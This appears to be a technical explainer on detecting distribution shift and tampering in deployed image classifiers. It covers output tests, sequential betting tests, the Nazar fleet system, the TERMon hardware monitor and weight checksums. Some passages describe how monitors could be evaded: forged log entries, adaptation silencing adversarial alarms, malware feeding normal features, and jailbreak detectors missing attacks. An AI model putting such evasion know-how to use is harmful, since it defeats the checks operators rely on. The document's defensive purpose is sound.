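Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) made the main correction to *Failing Loudly* in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. They compared output tests with tests on features, the numbers a neural network computes from an image before its final answer. They used chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina.

Output tests were clearly the best at detecting when a disease became more or less common, as the theory of Lipton and colleagues suggests. They were much weaker when the images or patients changed in other ways. They detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of men and women among the chest X-rays. With 250 mammogram exams, they detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, whereas nearly all the feature tests detected at least 80%. The best features generally came from networks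 trained on unlabelled images, perhaps because a network trained for one diagnosis tends to discard other information.

Some of these missed changes may be harmless, since a model can work equally well on images from two scanners, but an output test can't show whether the model still works as well. For the warehouse camera, a feature test could detect a new lens or picture setting that doesn't change the class shares, but the camera would have to report more data.

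Direct confirmation of the original results is limited. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reproduced some of the detection rates from *Failing Loudly* with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points, but it repeated tests on raw pixels and simple projections of them, not the tests on classifier outputs.

### Window size and delay

Larger windows can detect smaller shifts but take longer to fill. The table shows roughly how many outputs a chi-squared test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a change from the camera's usual shares of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. It assumes the test uses one frame a minute.

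| New shares (empty, person, vehicle) | Outputs needed | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 40 | 40 minutes |
| 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 330 | 5.5 hours |
| 0.57, 0.30, 0.13 | 920 | 15 hours |

A shift can also begin partway through a window. If the first change in the table began halfway through a window of 200, the differences would be half as large on average and the statistic would drop from 52.5 to around 13.

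Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect of window size on aerial images, with drones in mind. One of their classifiers was 98% accurate on familiar images and 84% accurate on images from another collection. Most tests detected this shift more often as the window grew from 16 to 64 images, although one did well even with 16. (These tests used features, not final outputs.)

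Judging images one at a time avoids waiting for a window to fill, but it was much less reliable. A threshold on confidence alone that detected 95% of shifted images also wrongly flagged 83% of the others. Nazar, a system for phones, applies a confidence threshold to each inference but then combines the results across the fleet.

Very large windows make even trivial changes statistically significant. If the operator used all 36,000 frames from an hour, a change from 60% "empty" and 10% "vehicle" to 59% and 11% would give a chi-squared statistic of 42. Amazon's cloud service for monitoring models therefore lets users set a minimum distance that matters, and tests whether the data have moved further than that (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022, *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*).

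A distance threshold that ignores sample size raises too many false alarms in small windows. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on data that hadn't changed. One method tested was the population stability index, which compares two histograms, and the alarm threshold was the usual 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 samples a day, and on fewer than two days with 200. This is expected because chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18 for 50 samples and ten histogram bars. The warehouse camera's output rule, which has a distance threshold of 0.15, would have the same weakness if the operator switched to much smaller windows.

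### Testing every hour

Even a correctly calibrated test is likely to produce a false alarm eventually if the operator keeps repeating it. At the 5% level, each hourly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

Checking after every output causes even more false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems that evaluate language models, tried a rolling test at the 5% level on two data sets. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams with no change in one data set and 67% in the other. On streams that did change, some of the apparent detections were also false alarms, because they came before the change.

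A Bonferroni correction can help here too. Dividing the 5% among the 8,760 hourly tests in a year raises the chi-squared critical value from 5.99 to 24.1. The example with 50 vehicles would still trigger an alarm, but detecting smaller shifts would require larger windows. The operator also has to fix the number of tests in advance, and the guarantee covers only that year.

### Betting against the reference

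Sequential tests allow continuous checking without a fixed end date. In one recent approach, a hypothetical gambler bets that the data have changed. The bets would not make a profit on average if the data hadn't changed, so a large profit is evidence of a shift.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use this approach to monitor deployed models. Their main test needs the correct answer for each input, however, and nobody supplies those for the warehouse camera. The method in Liu, Prinster and Orabona's *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) needs only one number per input, such as the entropy of the model's output. For the camera, it could work like this:

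1. The operator stores 10,000 entropy values from a period when the camera was working normally.
2. Each new value gets a rank *p*, the fraction of stored values that are no higher. If nothing has changed, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean close to 0.5.
3. Before each value arrives, the gambler chooses a bet *η* between −1 and 1. A positive bet wins if entropy is unusually high, and a negative one wins if it is unusually low.
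4. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. Each new value multiplies the stake by 1 + *κ*(*η*(*p* − 0.5) − |*η*|*ε*).
5. The alarm goes off when the stake reaches 100.

The term with *ε*, which is 0.016 in this example, is a small deduction on every bet to allow for sampling error in the stored values. The factor *κ*, here 1.94, sets the scale of the bets and keeps the stake from becoming negative.

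With a bet of 0.5, a value with rank 0.8 multiplies the stake by 1.27 and a value with rank 0.2 multiplies it by 0.69. If every new value had rank 0.8, the stake would pass 100 after 19 values. Real ranks vary, so the alarm would usually take longer.

If nothing has changed, the average stake over many imagined runs never rises above 1. The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 1%, since a higher chance would by itself push the average above 1. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however long the camera runs. There is also a 1% chance that the stored values are too unrepresentative for *ε* to cover the error, so the total false-alarm risk is about 2%.

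Like a frozen baseline, the reference stays fixed, whereas some earlier betting tests keep adding new values to theirs.

The gambler can use any betting rule based on past values without losing the guarantee, but the rule affects how quickly the test detects a shift. A gambler who bets steadily for months before a shift loses most of the stake and has to win it back, which delays detection. Liu and colleagues instead divide the initial stake among many bettors with different starting times, so that one begins just after the shift with its share intact. When a shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal values, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier ones.

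The guarantee assumes independent values from a distribution that doesn't change. The camera's entropy probably rises every evening at dusk, and the gambler would profit from that. The operator would need to rank each value against others from the same time of day and space the samples out. The bets also depend on the average rank, so if half the outputs become much more certain and half much less, the average can stay at 0.5 and the gambler wins nothing.

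Protection against false alarms also slows detection somewhat. In *What Changed?* (2026), a betting test produced no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. Its guarantee restarts after each alarm, so the risk of a false alarm accumulates if the operator keeps resetting the test.

An operator who expects to reset the monitor could instead control the average time to a false alarm, as Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. At one value a minute, an average of at least 43,200 values between false alarms is an average of at least 30 days. This guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will probably come eventually, but it usually allows faster detection.

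### One failure in 10,000

None of these tests is likely to detect a rare, targeted failure. Suppose an attacker makes the detector label a person "empty" in one frame out of 10,000. In a window of 10,000 frames, the count for "person" falls from an expected 3,000 to 2,999 and the count for "empty" rises from 6,000 to 6,001. The chi-squared statistic is 0.0005. The KS statistic can change by at most 0.0001, whereas its critical value is about 0.019 if the reference sample also has 10,000 frames.

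More data would hardly help, because an 80% chance of detecting the change would take around 190 million independent outputs. Even if every frame counted as independent, the camera would need more than seven months to produce that many, and the yard would have to stay the same throughout.

The camera analyses 864,000 frames a day, so one in 10,000 is about 86 frames. These barely change the day's average, but if they come one after another, they last nearly nine seconds, which may be long enough for a burglar to cross the yard.

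Shifts that affect more of the data can also be hard to find. When Rabanser and colleagues altered 10% of the images, their best method, using a window of 200, detected only 28% of the shifts. They suggest outlier detection for such cases. For single adversarial inputs, an operator needs a monitor that examines each inference, such as the hardware monitor TERMon.

### Harmless shifts and attacks

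A shift can also be real and harmless. The tests in *Failing Loudly* detected a difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which should be alike. Many of the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open. In another experiment, the researchers split a collection of object photographs by viewing angle, so that the reference images and the new ones showed opposite sides of the objects. The tests detected the change, but the classifier remained just as accurate.

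For the warehouse camera, the count of 50 vehicles instead of 20 could come from a busy delivery day, a reflection that looks like a van, or an altered model file. The statistic would be 52.5 in each case. Checking the model hash can help detect an altered file, but a matching hash wouldn't rule out an attack with a printed pattern.

To narrow down the cause, Roschewitz and colleagues suggest first using the outputs to estimate how common each class has become, then resampling the reference images to match. If the features still differ, the appearance of the images must have changed too. On the camera, this could distinguish extra deliveries from a reflection, although a reflection can be accidental or set up by an attacker.

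Rabanser and colleagues propose a check on whether the shift is harmful. A second classifier learns to tell old images from new ones and picks out the images that are most clearly new. A person labels these, and the operator checks how often the original model classifies them correctly. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole window, but it requires the images as well as the outputs.

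## Nazar: finding output shifts across a fleet of phones

A phone that runs its model twice a day would need more than three months to fill a window of 200 outputs. *Nazar* (Hao, Karayanni and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that instead pools the outputs of many phones to look for drift, meaning inputs that no longer resemble the model's training data. Rain, a move to another country or a poor lens can cause it.

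Hao's group built Nazar to keep models accurate, not to catch attackers, and tested it without any attacks. The results come from a 2023 preprint. (ASPLOS's *Program* (2025) lists a presentation of Nazar at that computer-systems conference in April 2025.)

### From the phone to the log

Nazar works like this:

1. After each inference, the phone compares the model's confidence with a threshold, 0.9 by default. If the confidence is lower, the phone flags the input as drifted.
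2. The phone sends the cloud a log entry with the result, its device ID, its location, the local time and the model version. The cloud can add other facts, such as the weather at that location.
3. In the background, the phone uploads a sample of the model's inputs, 1% by default.
4. The cloud periodically searches the log for attributes that the flagged entries share.
5. For each cause it finds, the cloud adapts a version of the model using the uploaded inputs and sends it to the phones. Each phone then uses the version that best matches its current conditions.

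All of this runs automatically by default, but the team that maintains the model can instead ask for alerts and decide when to adapt it.

### A threshold instead of a batch test

Hao and colleagues considered eight ways to detect drift. They ruled out six because those methods needed examples of drifted data, a second model, or a kind of computation that some compressed models don't support. That left the confidence threshold and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

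The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was slightly better than the threshold with batches of more than four pictures and worse with smaller ones. The researchers chose the threshold because batches are awkward to use. For example, they would have to decide how long a phone should wait to fill one. In one of their simulations, each phone took an average of two pictures a day, so a batch of five would take two and a half days. The batch might also mix snowy and sunny pictures, which would make it harder to identify the weather as the cause.

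The threshold is unreliable for single pictures. On a test set where half the pictures had one of 16 kinds of drift, its best F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for flagging every picture.

Pooling can make up for much of this noise. A detector that flags 80% of drifted pictures and 40% of clean ones would also have an F1 score of 0.73 on that test. If a fleet took 200 pictures in snow and 800 in clear weather, this detector would flag about 160 of the snow pictures and 320 of the clear-weather ones. If the pictures are independent, the gap between 80% and 40% is about 12 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

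### Searching the log for a cause

Suppose these 1,000 pictures come from an app that identifies animals. The phones contain one of two camera modules, A or B, and phones with module B sell mainly in the north, where it snows more. Snow causes drift, but both modules work properly. The log, which is invented, looks like this:

| Weather | Camera module | Entries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | A | 40 | 32 |
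| Snow | B | 160 | 128 |
| Clear | A | 720 | 288 |
| Clear | B | 80 | 32 |

The first step is frequent itemset mining, which looks for attributes, or combinations of up to three attributes, that often occur together with a flag. By default, a combination has to meet four conditions:

- Flagged entries with these attributes make up at least 1% of the log.
- They also make up at least 1% of all flagged entries.
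- At least 51% of the entries with these attributes have a flag. This is their flag rate. (The preprint calls it "confidence", but it has nothing to do with the model's confidence.)
- The risk ratio is at least 1.1. This is the flag rate with these attributes divided by the flag rate in the rest of the log.

Four candidates pass, and Nazar ranks them by risk ratio:

| Candidate | Flag rate | Flag rate in the rest of the log | Risk ratio |
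|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 80% | 40% | 2.00 |
| Snow and module B | 80% | 42% | 1.91 |
| Snow and module A | 80% | 47% | 1.71 |
| Module B | 67% | 42% | 1.58 |

The second step, set reduction, merges each narrow candidate into the highest-ranked broader one that contains it. Both combinations merge into "snow", leaving only "snow" and "module B".

The third step is counterfactual analysis. Nazar accepts the top candidate, snow, and removes the flags from all 200 snow entries, as if snow had caused no drift. Module B now has 32 flags in 240 entries (13%), so it no longer passes. Nazar correctly reports snow as the only cause.

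Now suppose module B also has a faulty coating, and the detector flags 64 of its 80 clear-weather pictures instead of 32. Module B now ranks first, with a risk ratio of 1.90 against 1.82 for snow. When Nazar removes module B's flags, snow keeps only 32 flags in 200 entries and fails. Nazar then returns to the narrower candidate it had merged into snow, "snow and module A", which still has 32 flags in 40 entries and passes. Nazar therefore reports two causes, "module B" and "snow and module A". Together they cover all the drifted pictures, but an engineer might wrongly conclude that snow doesn't affect module B.

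A camera module is a plausible cause of this kind. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues found that the same model can give very different outputs on different phones for nearly identical inputs. They list sensors and image processing among the possible reasons.

However, Nazar can find the module only if the log records it. Otherwise, Nazar may attribute the shift to the phone model, the location or individual phones, and someone has to investigate further.

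### Simulated phones and artificial weather

Hao and colleagues used two sets of pictures. One came from Cityscapes, a collection of photographs taken from cars in 50 European cities. They used the other, which showed 201 kinds of animals, to simulate an app for nature lovers. They added artificial rain, snow and fog to match weather records from January to April 2020.

They tested the search on the animal pictures with eight combinations of weather effects, including none. The score measured how closely Nazar's grouping of the pictures matched the true causes, with 1 as a perfect match. Mining alone scored between 0.77 and 1. Set reduction hardly changed the scores, but adding counterfactual analysis gave a perfect score in seven cases and 0.87 in the eighth, which had only snow.

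This is good evidence that the search can separate overlapping kinds of weather. But the true cause was always weather, which the log recorded, so the test doesn't show how well Nazar would find a faulty camera module or a cause missing from the log.

The flags also depend on what people photograph. Some animals are harder to identify than others, and when the researchers made the mix of animals more uneven, the detector flagged more pictures and accuracy fell. A region could therefore stand out in the log because of its wildlife, even if every phone there works properly.

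### Adapting the model without labels

Nazar has no record of which answers were right, so it adjusts the model with a method called TENT. TENT lowers the entropy of the model's outputs, which makes its answers on the new pictures more confident. Nazar changes only the layers that rescale values inside the network, so an update for ResNet50, a common image classifier, takes 0.4 megabytes instead of 92.

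Adapting separately to each cause worked much better than adapting one model to all of them together. In a test with 16 kinds of drift plus clean pictures, average accuracy was 38.7% without adaptation, 42.4% with one model adapted to all the pictures, and 61.5% with a separate version for each cause. The researchers supplied the correct causes in this test.

Using the wrong version can greatly reduce accuracy. A model adapted to fog was right on 66.7% of foggy pictures, but only 26.8% of clean pictures and 16.4% of those with other kinds of drift.

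On Cityscapes, the full Nazar system had 10.1% to 19.4% higher accuracy than a single adapted model, depending on the classifier. It did worse on the animal pictures when each location had a very uneven mix of species. With moderately severe weather effects, Nazar did no better than the single model until the researchers halved the number of updates, which gave each update more varied pictures. Even then, its gain over the single model was only 0.9%.

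### Using Nazar's search for security

For security monitoring, the most useful part is probably the cloud's search for anything the flagged phones have in common. Each phone needs only a noisy check that takes little compute. If an attacker slipped a bad model into an update and it lowered confidence on thousands of phones, the model version should stand out in the log. An operator could also log other attributes, such as the firmware version or the server that supplied the update. This is an inference from the design, as is everything that follows about attackers.

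The search is poorly suited to finding a single attacked phone. In a fleet of 10,000 phones that send equal numbers of entries, one phone accounts for 0.01% of the log. Even if the detector flagged all of its entries, they would be a hundredth of the 1% minimum. Lowering the minimum would make the search report more coincidences. The detector also would not flag an attack that makes the model confidently wrong, however many phones it affected.

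A compromised phone can also send false entries. In the first log above, eleven flagged entries with a model version that no other phone reported would be enough to create a false cause. They would make up just over 1% of the log and rank above snow. An attacker could hide the real cause by adding 114 unflagged snow entries, 23 for module A and 91 for module B. The flag rates for snow, and for snow with either module, would then fall just below 51%.

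One phone could send all of these entries unless the cloud limited how many it accepted from each device. With a limit, the attacker would need to control more phones. Signing the entries would help enforce the limit by showing which phone sent each one, but it wouldn't show whether the flag was true.

### When adaptation silences the alarm

Automatic adaptation is the most dangerous part of the design if an attacker is involved. Suppose a printed pattern makes a detector score a burglar 0.55 for "empty", 0.40 for "person" and 0.05 for "vehicle". The low confidence raises a flag. If enough such pictures reach the cloud, Nazar may treat them as a new kind of drift and adapt the model to them. The adaptation lowers entropy, which would tend to raise the score for "empty" because it is already the leading answer. Once that score passes 0.9, the flags stop even though the answer is still wrong.

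Hao and colleagues tested the last part of this process, but with ordinary drift rather than an attack. After adaptation, the detector flagged drifted pictures no more often than clean ones. They wanted this result, because snow no longer needs reporting once the model can handle it. In an attack, however, the same process would remove the evidence. The search and adaptation took 49.5 minutes on average, so the flags could stop less than an hour after the search began.

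An attacker who controls some phones could choose which pictures those phones upload. Nazar limits the damage somewhat because a phone uses an adapted version only for pictures whose attributes, such as weather or location, match the cause. But an attacker could target one city by sending false entries with that location.

Adaptation can also create weaknesses without poisoned data. In *Proactive Tracking and Adaptation of Model Derivatives for Reliable Machine Learning Systems*, Hao (2026) warns that adapting a model can introduce vulnerabilities, and recommends differential testing, which compares how related models behave.

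A security team should therefore turn off automatic adaptation and look at the pictures behind each suspected cause before approving an update. It could also keep the original model in the cloud and run it on the uploaded sample. Like the frozen traffic reference, the original model would keep showing low confidence on the attacker's pictures after the adapted model had stopped. Nazar doesn't provide such a reference because it keeps adapting even the version for clean pictures.

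### Pictures and locations in the cloud

Nazar's 1% sample can contain a lot of private material. Someone who takes 20 pictures a day with the app would upload about 73 a year. An app that analyses ten video frames a second for an hour a day would upload 360 pictures a day. Some might show faces, documents or the inside of a home. Users don't see Nazar at work. Hao and colleagues leave better privacy protection to future work.

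The search doesn't need the pictures, so an operator who wants only alarms can turn off the uploads, though investigators would then have less evidence. As a compromise, the operator could collect a few pictures, with the owner's permission, after the search finds a suspicious pattern.

Another option, described in the textbook chapter *On-Device Learning*, is to adapt the model on the phone, which keeps the pictures there. But Nazar does this in the cloud because many phones lack the computing power. Training on the phones would also make it harder to check what the model was learning from.

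Even without pictures, the log shows where each phone was whenever its owner used the app. The operator could store the city instead of exact coordinates, and the hour instead of the second, which should be enough to find a pattern like snow. Removing the device ID would protect people further, but then the cloud could no longer limit the number of entries from each phone.

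## TERMon: a hardware monitor of inference behaviour

Sateesan and Dushku (2026) describe TERMon, a small circuit on the device that compares each run of the model with the model's normal behaviour. It checks each inference separately, whereas Nazar needs outputs from many phones and the window tests need many outputs from one device. In their tests, TERMon reliably detected badly corrupted models but missed most unfamiliar pictures and most pictures altered to fool the model.

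### Flipped bits and one-off anomalies

TERMon is mainly meant to detect damage to a model's weights while they are in memory. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, list low supply voltage, ageing and radiation among the causes of flipped bits. An attacker can also flip bits with Rowhammer, which accesses rows of memory so often that charge leaks from neighbouring rows.

The damage depends on which bit is flipped. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last digit bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping its top exponent bit turns it into 1.7 × 10³⁸, which outweighs everything else in its layer.

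The camera's attestation would miss this, because the model file in storage hasn't changed.

A flipped weight stays flipped until someone reloads the model. Sateesan and Dushku call this a persistent anomaly, and each inference gives the monitor another chance to detect it. Slow sensor degradation is also persistent. A single adversarial picture is a one-off anomaly, so the monitor has only one inference in which to detect it.

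### Eight features with a range for each

TERMon reduces each inference to eight numbers, called features. Three come from activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. The table gives invented ranges and readings for one frame from the warehouse camera.

| Feature | Source | Range for "person" | This frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Input picture | 0.08 to 0.81 | 0.46 |
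| Standard deviation | Input picture | 0.05 to 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Mean activation | First convolutional layer | 0.06 to 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Share of zeros | First convolutional layer | 0.31 to 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Largest activation | First fully connected layer | 4 to 19 | **31** |
| Confidence | Output | 0.41 to 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Lead over the second answer | Output | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Entropy (bits) | Output | 0.00 to 1.57 | 0.57 |

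The camera classifies the frame as "person", so TERMon uses the ranges for that class. The largest activation is above 19, and one feature out of range is enough for TERMon to flag the frame. The three output features look just like those of a clear view, so a monitor that checked only the outputs would have passed it.

To set the ranges, the operator runs the undamaged model on normal pictures and groups the readings by the model's answer. For each answer *c* and feature *j*, the range runs from ℓ to *h*, where

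ℓ = the α/(2*d*) quantile and *h* = the 1 − α/(2*d*) quantile.

A quantile is the value below which a given share of the readings falls. *d* is the number of features, 8, and α is the false-positive rate the operator will accept. If α is 1%, each range leaves out the lowest and highest 0.0625% of normal readings. Each feature is then out of range in 0.125% of normal inferences, and at least one of the eight is out of range in at most 1%.

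These limits depend on very few pictures. Sateesan and Dushku used 50,000 pictures in ten classes, or about 5,000 per answer, so only about three readings lie beyond each limit. Even so, TERMon flagged 1.03% of 8,000 normal test pictures, which is close to the target.

Flagging a reading when any single feature deviates works better than adding up the deviations when an anomaly affects only one or two features. Limeira and colleagues' feature rule for camera traffic had the same advantage. When Sateesan and Dushku drastically reduced the contrast of images, a threshold on the input's standard deviation alone detected 82.4% of them. The Mahalanobis distance, which combines all eight features into one measure of how far a reading is from the class average, detected 27.6%.

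### The range check as a circuit

TERMon turns the ranges into patterns of bits, which a circuit can compare very quickly. Suppose the camera's ranges for the largest activation are 4 to 19 for "person", 5 to 22 for "vehicle" and 2 to 11 for "empty". In order, the six limits are 2, 4, 5, 11, 19 and 22. The circuit writes a 1 for each limit that the reading has passed and a 0 for each of the others. (Reaching a lower limit counts as passing it.)

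A reading of 12 becomes 111100, and a reading of 31 becomes 111111. The pattern for "person" is 11\*\*00, where an asterisk matches either 0 or 1. The first two bits must be 1 because any reading of at least 4 has also passed 2. The last two must be 0 because the reading may not exceed 19. The middle two can be either because they belong to limits of other classes. A reading of 12 therefore matches the pattern, but 31 doesn't.

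Ten classes give 20 limits per feature, so eight features give 160 bits. TERMon compares these bits with all ten class patterns at once and uses the result for the class the model chose. This gave the same decision as an ordinary numerical comparison on every inference Sateesan and Dushku checked.

TERMon was built on a PYNQ-Z2, a small board that combines an ordinary processor with an FPGA (a chip with reconfigurable circuits). It used about 7% of the FPGA's logic cells and took two clock cycles per decision, or 15 nanoseconds at its top speed.

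However, the neural network and the calculation of the eight features still ran as software on the board's processor, and the 15 nanoseconds don't include either. Relying on software also undermines the main security argument for a hardware monitor, which is that it keeps working if malware takes over the software. On this board, malware could send the circuit eight normal feature values. Sateesan and Dushku exclude such tampering from their threat model and leave a hardware version of the feature calculation to future work.

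### Two flags in three inferences

A healthy model gets a flag about once in 100 inferences, so TERMon doesn't raise an alarm at the first one. It waits until at least two of the last three inferences have flags. If each inference has an independent probability *p* of a flag, the probability of an alarm from any three is

P = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

The first term is the probability of exactly two flags, which can happen in three ways, and the second is the probability of three.

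| Model | *p* | P |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.0103 | 0.0003 |
| Harmful corruption with the fewest flags | 0.665 | 0.74 |
| Corruption that puts every inference out of range | 1 | 1 |

In the middle case, the probability of an alarm within twelve inferences is at least 99%, and the warehouse camera would take 1.2 seconds to run them. But a single adversarial picture can't trigger the alarm, however abnormal its features are. To catch one-off anomalies, an operator has to act on single flags and accept many more false alarms.

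The formula is too optimistic for a camera, because consecutive frames are not independent. Sateesan and Dushku acknowledge that their rule still needs testing on ordered sequences. False alarms add up quickly at ten frames a second. Where they would be a problem, Sateesan and Dushku suggest requiring four flags in six inferences.

### Random damage to a small network

The test network had about 600,000 weights and was 84% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that Rabanser and colleagues also used. In three separate series, Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in its FP32 weights and tested the model after 1, 10, 50, 100, 200 and 500 flips. Each cell gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, followed by the share of inferences that TERMon flagged.

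| Bits flipped | Series 1 | Series 2 | Series 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, 1.0% | None, 1.0% | None, 1.0% |
| 10 | None, 1.0% | 72.7, 100% | None, 1.0% |
| 50 | 49.6, 66.6% | 72.7, 100% | None, 1.0% |
| 100 | 49.6, 66.5% | 72.7, 100% | None, 1.0% |
| 200 | 49.6, 66.6% | 73.3, 100% | None, 1.1% |
| 500 | 61.8, 81.4% | 73.3, 100% | 73.7, 100% |

TERMon flagged inferences in the eight harmless cases about as often as in the undamaged model. In the ten harmful cases, it flagged 66.5% to 100% of inferences, with an average of 88.1%. The number of flips did not reliably predict the damage, since ten flips ruined one model and 200 left another intact.

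Sateesan and Dushku conclude that detection is proportional to the effect on behaviour, but their results cover only the two extremes. No model lost between 0.1 and 49.6 points, so it is unclear whether TERMon would detect a loss of five points. Three rows also show an identical loss of 49.6 points, probably because of the same bad flip, so the ten harmful cases are not independent evidence.

The researchers repeated the test with FP8 weights, which have only eight bits. Five of the 18 damaged models lost 73.8 points, and TERMon flagged every inference. In all five, a flip had turned a weight into NaN, the code for an invalid number, which is easy to detect. Oddly, the model in one series failed at 100 flips, worked normally at 200 and failed again at 500, although the flips were supposed to accumulate.

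Weights stored as 8-bit integers, which are common on edge devices, were too robust for the test, as even 500 random bit flips hardly affected accuracy. But *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) reports that ten carefully chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with 8-bit weights from about 70% to 0.18%. TERMon has no results for attacks of this kind.

The best evidence that behaviour monitoring can detect them comes from *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a similar design that collects statistics from every layer and passes them to a classifier trained on examples of attacked models. It detected 95% to 96% of targeted attacks on three image classifiers. When an attacker also tried to keep the statistics normal, its accuracy was still at least 93.8%.

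BARE-AI's accuracy was lower, at 70% to 75%, when the flips affected only the mantissa bits of floating-point weights, and it gave false positives on 10% to 15% of clean cases. All these figures come from a combination of three classifiers running in software. The planned chip uses a much smaller network, and the paper doesn't report how well that network detects attacks.

### Unfamiliar and altered pictures

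TERMon did much worse when the weights were intact and the input was the problem. These are the results at the same settings, with about 1% false positives:

| Pictures | Flagged |
|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10 with very low contrast | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with heavy artificial fog | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with strong blur | Under 2.3% |
| Successful PGD attacks | 16.1% |
| Successful FGSM attacks | 1.3% |

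The network can only output animal and vehicle labels, so it mislabels every house number. TERMon still failed to flag 86% of them. It detected low contrast because low contrast directly reduces the input's standard deviation, which is one of TERMon's features. Blur changes several features slightly but pushes few of them out of range, so TERMon might miss a smeared lens on the warehouse camera.

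If the change lasts, counting flags over a longer period would help. TERMon would flag about 27 of 200 house numbers, compared with two of 200 normal pictures, and a test on windows of outputs could easily detect that difference.

FGSM and PGD are standard ways of making adversarial pictures. FGSM changes every pixel slightly in a single step, in the direction that increases the model's error, while PGD takes many smaller steps. Sateesan and Dushku counted only the pictures that fooled the network.

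Using separate ranges for each class helped TERMon detect PGD attacks. With one set of ranges for all classes, the detection rate fell from 16.1% to 4.1%. A successful attack changes the model's answer, so TERMon applies the ranges of the wrong class. Some of the picture's features may not fit those ranges. Separate ranges didn't help against FGSM, where the detection rate was barely above the false-positive rate.

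Adding features did not solve the problem. With the Mahalanobis distance, using 232 features instead of eight raised the detection rate for house numbers only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

### A high AUROC with few detections

Output entropy, one of TERMon's features, detects only 2.8% of house numbers when the threshold is set for 1% false positives, even though its AUROC of 0.836 looks good. That AUROC means a random house number has an 83.6% chance of higher entropy than a random normal picture.

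Both figures can be right, as this invented example shows:

| Entropy (bits) | Normal pictures | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 700 | 110 |
| 0.3 to 1.0 | 200 | 320 |
| 1.0 to 2.2 | 90 | 540 |
| Above 2.2 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Most unfamiliar pictures have higher entropy than most normal ones, and the AUROC is 0.83. But a few normal pictures, such as a dark, blurry cat that could be a dog, are very hard to classify and also have high entropy. Keeping false positives at 1% requires a threshold above nearly all of these, at 2.2 bits, which misses 97% of the unfamiliar pictures. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 bits would detect 57% of them but flag 10% of the normal pictures. An operator should therefore ask for the detection rate at the false-positive rate they intend to use.

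The same problem affects detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model ignore its safety training. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found cases where a detector had a high AUROC but missed most attacks of one type at a strict threshold. They also found that thresholds often don't transfer to real use. One detector, set for 5% false positives on a tidy collection of prompts, flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. TERMon's 1.03% comes from test pictures in the same collection as the training pictures, so its rate on a real camera could also be higher.

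### Checks on the stored weights

Instead of watching the model's behaviour, a device can check directly whether its weights have changed.

RADAR divides the weights into groups and stores a two-bit checksum for each group in protected memory on the chip. To calculate it, RADAR adds up the group's weights, divides the sum by 256 and by 128, rounds both results down, and records whether each is odd (1) or even (0). A sum of 300 gives 1 and 2, so the checksum is 10. If an attacker flips the top bit of a weight of 5, the weight becomes −123 and the sum falls to 172. The results are now 0 and 1, so the checksum is 01 and no longer matches the stored one.

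Two flips in opposite directions would cancel out. RADAR makes this hard to exploit by using a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights and by mixing weights from different places in each group. On ResNet-18 it detected about 9.6 of 10 targeted flips and added less than 2% to the running time. It then set every weight in the affected groups to zero, which raised accuracy from 0.18% to between 61% and 66%, depending on group size.

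RADAR is weaker on the lower bits, because flipping one of them often leaves the checksum unchanged. But an attacker who avoids the top bits needs more flips. On a smaller network, the same damage took about 30 flips of the second-highest bit instead of ten of the highest.

*HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) stores an 8-bit hash for each of the layers where a bit flip would do the most harm. The hash always changes if only one weight in the layer changes. If several change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that it stays the same. HASHTAG detected every attack on six networks by checking only one to five layers of each. It had no false alarms, because unchanged weights always produce the same hash. But it can't detect a change in a layer it doesn't check.

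| Event | TERMon | RADAR and HASHTAG |
|---|---|---|
| Flip with no effect on accuracy | Almost never reports it | HASHTAG reports it in a checked layer, RADAR mainly if it is a top bit |
| Flip that ruins accuracy | Usually reports it | Same as above |
| Failing sensor or unfamiliar scene | Sometimes reports it | Never report it |
| Adversarial picture | Rarely reports it | Never report it |

Sateesan and Dushku recommend integrity checks where recovery causes little disruption, and TERMon where it causes a lot. If a satellite had to stop working and reload its model after every harmless bit flip, the checks could disrupt its work more than the faults would. The warehouse camera can reload its model from local storage in seconds, so it makes more sense to report every change there.

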